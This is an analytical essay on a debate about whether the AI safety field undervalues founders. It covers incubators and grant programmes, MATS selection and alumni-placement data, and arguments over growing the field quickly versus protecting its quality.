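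The organisations that people on both sides admire were mostly founded by people who already knew the subject. Kidd lists METR as a success and L Rudolf L praises it, and its founder, Beth Barnes, is a researcher. Nanda struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. One commenter suggested Apollo. Another pointed to its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it began, but a third could find no sign that he had worked in AI safety before. Apollo may therefore be a counterexample to Nanda's rule, but its founder, Hobbhahn, was a researcher, so it doesn't support the case for founders from other backgrounds.

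Kidd's best examples of those founders come from field-building. He and a founder of BlueDot Impact both came from university effective altruism groups. They had experience organising people, but neither was known for research. This supports Nanda's advice more than Habryka's. But nobody in the debate listed the experienced founders who failed, so the examples can't show how much experience improves the odds of success.

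The 80,000 Hours career review *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates what such founders achieve. BlueDot has a staff of seven. More than 7,000 people have taken its courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1%, the estimate would be about ten careers, not many more than the seven that went into running the courses.

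Incubators publish more about the money their founders raise than about what the organisations accomplish:

- Catalyze, a nonprofit, took eleven organisations through its first programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. It now counts about fifteen, most of which have raised six or seven figures. Before the pilot, it set itself a target in the *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*: at least 30% of the organisations should each raise more than $1 million within a year. Six or seven figures could mean $100,000 or nearly $10 million, so the later summary does not reveal whether it succeeded. It also leaves open how Catalyze did against another target, for at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years.
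- Halcyon Futures both makes grants and invests in companies. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in a profile on Founder Lodge that it helped launch more than twenty organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million.
- Seldon's first batch raised more than $10 million between them. When somebody asked how much of this would have happened anyway, co-founder Esben Kran credited Seldon with at least $565,000 of direct investment. He also said that it had made one company's funding round possible and had kept out a "predatory investor".

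Seldon's answer is the most useful of these because it separates what the startups raised from what the programme added. The added investment Kran could quantify is only about a twentieth of the total, though it excludes the round he credited to Seldon without giving an amount. The programmes' totals also overlap. Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI computation happens, was in Seldon's first batch and received investment from Ralston's fund. Kidd also credits Halcyon with helping to launch it.

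Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about how good the results are. Kidd named seven organisations that Halcyon had helped, including Lucid, Goodfire and Transluce, as a reason for optimism. Habryka said that he was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and confused or neutral about the rest. He offered to bet on how well they would turn out over five years, as judged by a small panel of trusted people. The panel's judgement would be a better test of the organisations than the amount of money they raise.

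### Which remedies people have taken up

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is the most direct response to Kidd's request for grant calls. The funder describes it as its first call for founders. The programme combines the open call with talent scouts, a reward for successful referrals, and pitch days and workshops that it runs with other organisations. New teams can apply for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months. They don't need to have a legal entity yet, and the funder wants founders to pay themselves properly. If the idea works, they can apply for up to $20 million to launch, and sometimes far more. Hobbhahn's starter package would fall comfortably within the range for the first grant.

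Coefficient Giving does not credit Kidd for any of this, and Muehlhauser wrote that it had already headhunted founders several times. It also advises would-be founders to talk first to anyone working on the same problem, and says they may conclude that they would do better to start a team inside an existing organisation. Kidd's essay does not include this advice.

Kidd's influence is clearer in the *Founder Toolkit*, a guide on AISafety.com that Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) announced in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*. They built it largely because Kidd, who kept sending founders the same links, suggested it. It lists incubators, fiscal sponsors, investors and practical articles. One of the investors is a $100 million fund run by Menlo Ventures and Anthropic, so the guide makes it easier to find the kind of money that worried the commenter who wrote about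 capture.

80,000 Hours has done about half of what Kidd asked of careers advisers. By spring 2026 it was recommending field-building as one of the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, even for people who would also do well in research. Its review of field-building includes founders, whom it describes as needed to try promising ideas that nobody has seriously attempted. It also supports part of Kidd's argument about incentives, saying that the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job and that employers outside AI safety value field-building less. One think tank received thousands of applications for a policy fellowship but only a few qualified ones for a job helping to run it.

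MATS has made the change that Kidd could make himself, by adding a founding and field-building track. The track gives fellows twelve weeks to build and launch something, with weekly guidance from people who have done so before, and some can continue for another six to twelve months. MATS now says that it trains "researchers and founders". In the winter 2027 round, technical and non-technical tracks pay the same stipend of $6,400 a month, which removes one financial reason to choose research, at least during the fellowship.

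Media attention is harder to measure. The host of *Into AI Safety* invited any founder reading Kidd's essay onto the show in the comments under it, and Kidd then gave a round of interviews himself.

Coefficient Giving's largest grants for new organisations still go to distinguished researchers. Its biggest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment for years. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved this field-building project twelve days after first speaking to him. Tailwind has broader criteria and would consider someone whose main strength is communication or spotting talent. Its grants will show whether a founder without a research reputation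 can get an answer as quickly.

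## Whether growing the field faster helps or harms

Kidd's multiplier argument assumes that growth is good. A founder who brings fifty people into AI safety multiplies whatever those people go on to do, including any harm. Someone who thinks the field should grow slowly could agree with everything Kidd says about founders' status and still reject his main reason for raising it. Habryka comes close to this position. He wants many more organisations but doubts that scaling up applied safety research has made much difference so far.

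Kidd has estimated how large the field should be. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, which collects his posts on LessWrong, he assumes that aligning advanced AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, which he puts at 90,000 engineers and scientists for nine years, or 810,000 years of labour. He also assumes that AI assistants will make each researcher thirty times as productive, and that the field will have about three years to use them. Dividing 810,000 by 30 × 3 gives 9,000 researchers. Shlegeris thought this kind of calculation "a bit too wacky to be that informative", partly because two of the assumptions come from people whose predictions conflict. Garrett Baker, another reader, objected that some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't always speed it up. The result is also between two and five times Kidd's estimate of the field's current size, which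 is well short of the growth he calls for in *AI safety undervalues founders*.

### Filtering out weak candidates

Kidd writes that he doesn't really understand the worry that fast growth would dilute the field's quality. His organisation, MATS, took it more seriously in May 2023, when it responded to critics of "mass movement building" who said that fast-growing programmes train more researchers than anyone can employ, help people into capabilities work, and fill the field with naive or overly deferential views. MATS called these "real and important concerns". It said it required fellows to know as much as someone who had taken an introductory safety course, and paid much less than an industry internship. One month in, fellows also had to write down which threat they were working on and how their project would reduce it.

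By 2025 Kidd was relying mainly on later filters. If outreach brings in many weak candidates, he argues, funders and advanced training programmes can keep their standards high, and forums can moderate more strictly. As a last resort, funders can cut grants. He also doubts that growth would lower the average quality of research, because most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. Even if it did, he expects total impact to rise.

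Kidd is right about the total good the field does if newcomers don't affect anyone else's work. A newcomer who does a tenth as much good as the average researcher lowers the average but still adds to the total. His critics, however, think newcomers make other people's work harder. Kidd's last resort also fits poorly with his complaint about funders who are averse to growth.

Habryka argues that people a field turns away believe they deserve its money and jobs, so they become adversaries of those doing the selecting, and almost every signal of talent becomes less reliable. In the worst case, capable groups try to worsen the field's judgement so that they can get in. He compares this to a lemons market, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so distrust every seller. He also points to elite universities, which face pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

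Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants at MATS, but wondered whether it would come with time. He considers the problem universities face undesirable but survivable. His experience is weak evidence against Habryka's argument, because he wouldn't notice any pressure from applicants who study what MATS rewards and tailor their applications to it.

Another commenter cited Eternal September, early internet users' name for the time when newcomers began joining their discussion groups faster than anyone could teach them the customs. The commenter argued that a slowly growing field has time to teach newcomers before they have to teach others. Filtering applicants takes money and skilled people's time, and reviewers overlook more good candidates as applications pile up. Filters at advanced programmes come too late to protect local groups, where beginners need strong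 peers to develop. The commenter suspected that a few researchers produce most of the field's value, and that a high density of talent attracts such people more than the field's size does.

A field-builder who sided with Kidd pointed out that investment banks and trading firms seem to cope with many applicants who game their criteria, but conceded that AI safety often has much poorer feedback on whether someone is doing anything useful.

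MATS has some data on how well filtering works. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and around 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). Language models did the early screening and scoring, so mentors only had to consider about 600 applicants, which partly answers the complaint about experts' time. Mentors almost never chose anyone who scored near the bottom of those 600, which suggests that the scores identify the weakest candidates.

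They are much less useful for predicting who will do well. In three earlier rounds, the information MATS had from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The true relationship may be stronger, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who are probably more alike than the applicants as a whole. Still, according to the analysis, the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. If so, Kidd can't count on later filters to make up for a weaker pool.

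The same analysis offers mild support for Habryka. People who reapply do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they get through the early stages more often, and the gap narrows once they reach the mentors. They may have learned how to pass the tests, become better researchers, or been stronger to begin with. MATS can't yet tell these explanations apart.

### Has MATS improved?

In his exchange with Habryka, Kidd said MATS had raised its bar in every round for four years. It admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. He added that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, had consistently risen. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the median participant had obviously got worse over the last few rounds.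 He said half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. Kidd said this last claim was wrong.

MATS's acceptance rate doesn't help settle this. Habryka pointed out that his theory predicts a falling rate, because more people will try to get in as the rewards grow. The rate would also fall if MATS became better known. Kidd said he hadn't meant the rate as evidence on its own.

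The ratings and coding scores are more informative, and MATS has since analysed both. The figures in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* cover these rounds:

| Round | Mean mentor rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or higher | Correlation between coding score and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% | No figure |
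| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% | +0.02 |

When Kidd made his claim in November 2025, ratings had not risen consistently over the three most recent completed rounds, though the next round was better. Ratings may have risen between 2022 and 2024, before these figures begin, but the figures don't show the steady recent improvement he described or the decline that Habryka saw.

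The coding scores are worse evidence of quality. They predicted admission fairly well, since applicants who met the mentors' standard had outscored those who didn't in 70% to 78% of possible pairings. But among admitted applicants, the scores were practically unrelated to how well mentors thought a fellow had done. In summer 2025, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission (a correlation of −0.33 for each). This could be an effect of selection, since an applicant who codes badly probably needs some other strength to get in. The pattern had mostly disappeared by winter 2026. MATS's analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

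Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted little more than machine learning skill. Kidd called this "basically correct" and said he saw the change as "a feature, not a bug". They largely agree about what has changed, but Kidd judges fellows by how well they carry out research, while Habryka cares more about whether they understand the danger and can think strategically. Kidd acknowledged that the share of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen, though he thought their number had generally grown with the programme.

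Mentors give fellows a separate mark for knowledge of AI safety, but it is hard to settle the question with those marks. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor, something like overall quality, accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation across four marks. So a mentor who likes a fellow's experiments will probably also give a generous mark for understanding risk.

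Simon Lermen attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 rounds and guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The earlier round had more people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. He thought Habryka's remark about existential risk was "sadly somewhat true" and had met some people in 2025 who seemed never to have considered the subject, though most were very concerned about it. His impression fits another reader's suggestion that early rounds had a slightly lower average but a wider spread. If a few exceptional people do most of the good, a programme can raise its average and still become less valuable.

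A MATS mentor in the same discussion cared less whether researchers worry about extinction than whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Most projects at the latest poster session looked shallow to him. He blamed career incentives as much as selection, because a fellow benefits most from a project that strangers can assess quickly, even when the mentor would prefer three months of careful thought.

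Some people also want MATS to test understanding of the arguments about AI risk, because it has no control over what fellows do after they leave. A fellow who understands those arguments is probably less likely to take a job making AI more powerful.

### Where recruits end up

The best example of recruitment going wrong came from someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The recruiter's most obvious success was a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it in 2025.

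The recruiter called this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that have the opposite of their intended effect. A short conversation can redirect someone's career, but a recruiter learns little about the person and has almost no control over what they do later. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most confused. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, so the story is a reason to recruit carefully but only weak evidence that recruiting is a mistake.

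Kidd replied that about 2% of MATS alumni did capabilities work at frontier labs, by his estimate, while 80% worked in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni of MATS and other fellowships, also found in preliminary results that around 80% were still in AI safety.

A March 2026 comment, evidently also by Kidd, gave the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs as only 8 to 1. If 80% still worked in safety, about 10% would work in capabilities, five times his earlier figure of 2%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 2% covers only frontier labs, while the ratio covers capabilities jobs anywhere. This is a guess, because he didn't define capabilities work in either comment.

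The line between safety and capabilities work has been hard to draw before. MATS first reported from its 2024 alumni survey that 7% worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1% after removing people outside the survey's scope. Kidd gave 4.1%, or three people out of 74, as the result of a wider count. According to *MATS alumni impact analysis*, one of the three described a job that combined alignment with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Some alumni on safety teams at the big AI companies selected both safety and capabilities.

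Even at the less flattering ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, MATS does more good than harm if each safety researcher offsets more than an eighth of the harm done by a capabilities researcher. MATS estimated in 2023 that one more median fellow in safety was worth five to ten median capabilities researchers, because many of the latter worked on things like image generation. The March 2026 comment raised the estimate to around a hundred, but allowed that ten was not unreasonable. Even a tenth of the lowest estimate would exceed the one-eighth needed.

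The more serious disagreement is about people Kidd counts as successes. About 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, and the recruiter said this would be very alarming in Kidd's position. Habryka thinks working at the leading companies has pushed many safety researchers to understate the danger. Another commenter asked why a field short of money should make hiring easier for such rich companies, though that objection is weaker now that funding has grown. Even if this 22% and the 10% in capabilities did harm, the other 58% in safety would outnumber them, but the net effect would depend on what each group achieved. Kidd called the concern valid but disagreed with it on balance. He thinks AI safety must grow to solve alignment in time, and accepts that "some people will end up working on counter-productive things".

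Jeremy Gillen, the commenter who admired how MATS is run but not what it works on, said recruitment can also fail less visibly, when people set out to work on the right problem but slip into an easier, useless one. The multiplier then applies to useless work. He said this was a particularly large problem with founders of new organisations. As an example, he said MATS had removed nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people and that he had offered both of them help with hiring. Gillen confirmed that he had meant those two and admitted that his comment was a "very low effort criticism".

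His general point doesn't depend on them. By one reader's rough count, an early round had six mentors working on the theory of agency, while a recent, much larger round had two. MATS has certainly moved towards experiments. Whether it has therefore moved towards easier problems depends on which problems matter, and Gillen himself says that most of the field disagrees with him.

### How much a founder can lose

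Cleo Nardo argued that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Suppose a venture is equally likely to create or destroy an amount of value *V*. An investor who puts in 1 unit of money and would receive any gain can lose only that unit, so the investor's expected return is (*V* − 1)/2. This return grows with *V*, which makes bold founders attractive to investors. The expected value for the world is (*V* − *V*)/2, or zero, however large *V* is.

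This is a good reply to anyone who recommends boldness merely because venture capitalists like it. It doesn't quite show that founders should avoid risk, since a risk with more expected good than harm is still worth taking. The better argument for caution is the unilateralist's curse, which Nardo also mentioned. If many people could each start a risky project, whoever goes ahead is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value.

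Kidd thinks a safety startup is relatively unlikely to do significant harm, because so many people throughout the economy are already trying to make AI more powerful. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group, and perhaps for Mechanize and Calaveras, which both supply material for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

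That comparison makes the field look better than it is, because it includes only one kind of harmful startup but every kind of helpful organisation. Kidd said he was sure there were other harmful ones. Habryka added that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. One commenter disputed the harm, arguing that suitable environments could teach models to lie less, which would make deliberate deception easier to spot. Habryka agreed that some might help but expected most to be ordinary capabilities work, such as a Wikipedia navigation exercise that its makers promote as a cure for false answers.

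Counting organisations also ignores their size. In the discussion of Bergal's post, a commenter said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, from efforts to build up the community concerned about AI risk. The commenter thought that, if these companies count, those efforts have probably done far more harm than good. Habryka replied that counting the companies means also counting the benefits of a community that has worried publicly about the danger for years, though he still found it plausible that the balance was negative. Kidd's exception for frontier companies therefore covers the cases that matter most, and it is more relevant to a campaign for founders than to a programme that trains researchers.

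MATS itself was wary of founders in 2023. In the comments under its post on movement building, someone replying for MATS (probably Kidd, who had written the post) warned that bad "AI safety" projects might win over new funders and the public while only making AI easier to sell. The commenter wrote, "Empowering founders of such projects is not a goal of MATS," and added that MATS could be less choosy about its fellows once the field had grown a bit while keeping its focus on existential risk.

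The field has since grown, and MATS now trains founders. Habryka doubts that the focus has survived, and MATS seems to have relaxed at least one safeguard. Lermen recalls having to take an introductory safety course before the summer 2023 round, but not before the summer 2025 round.
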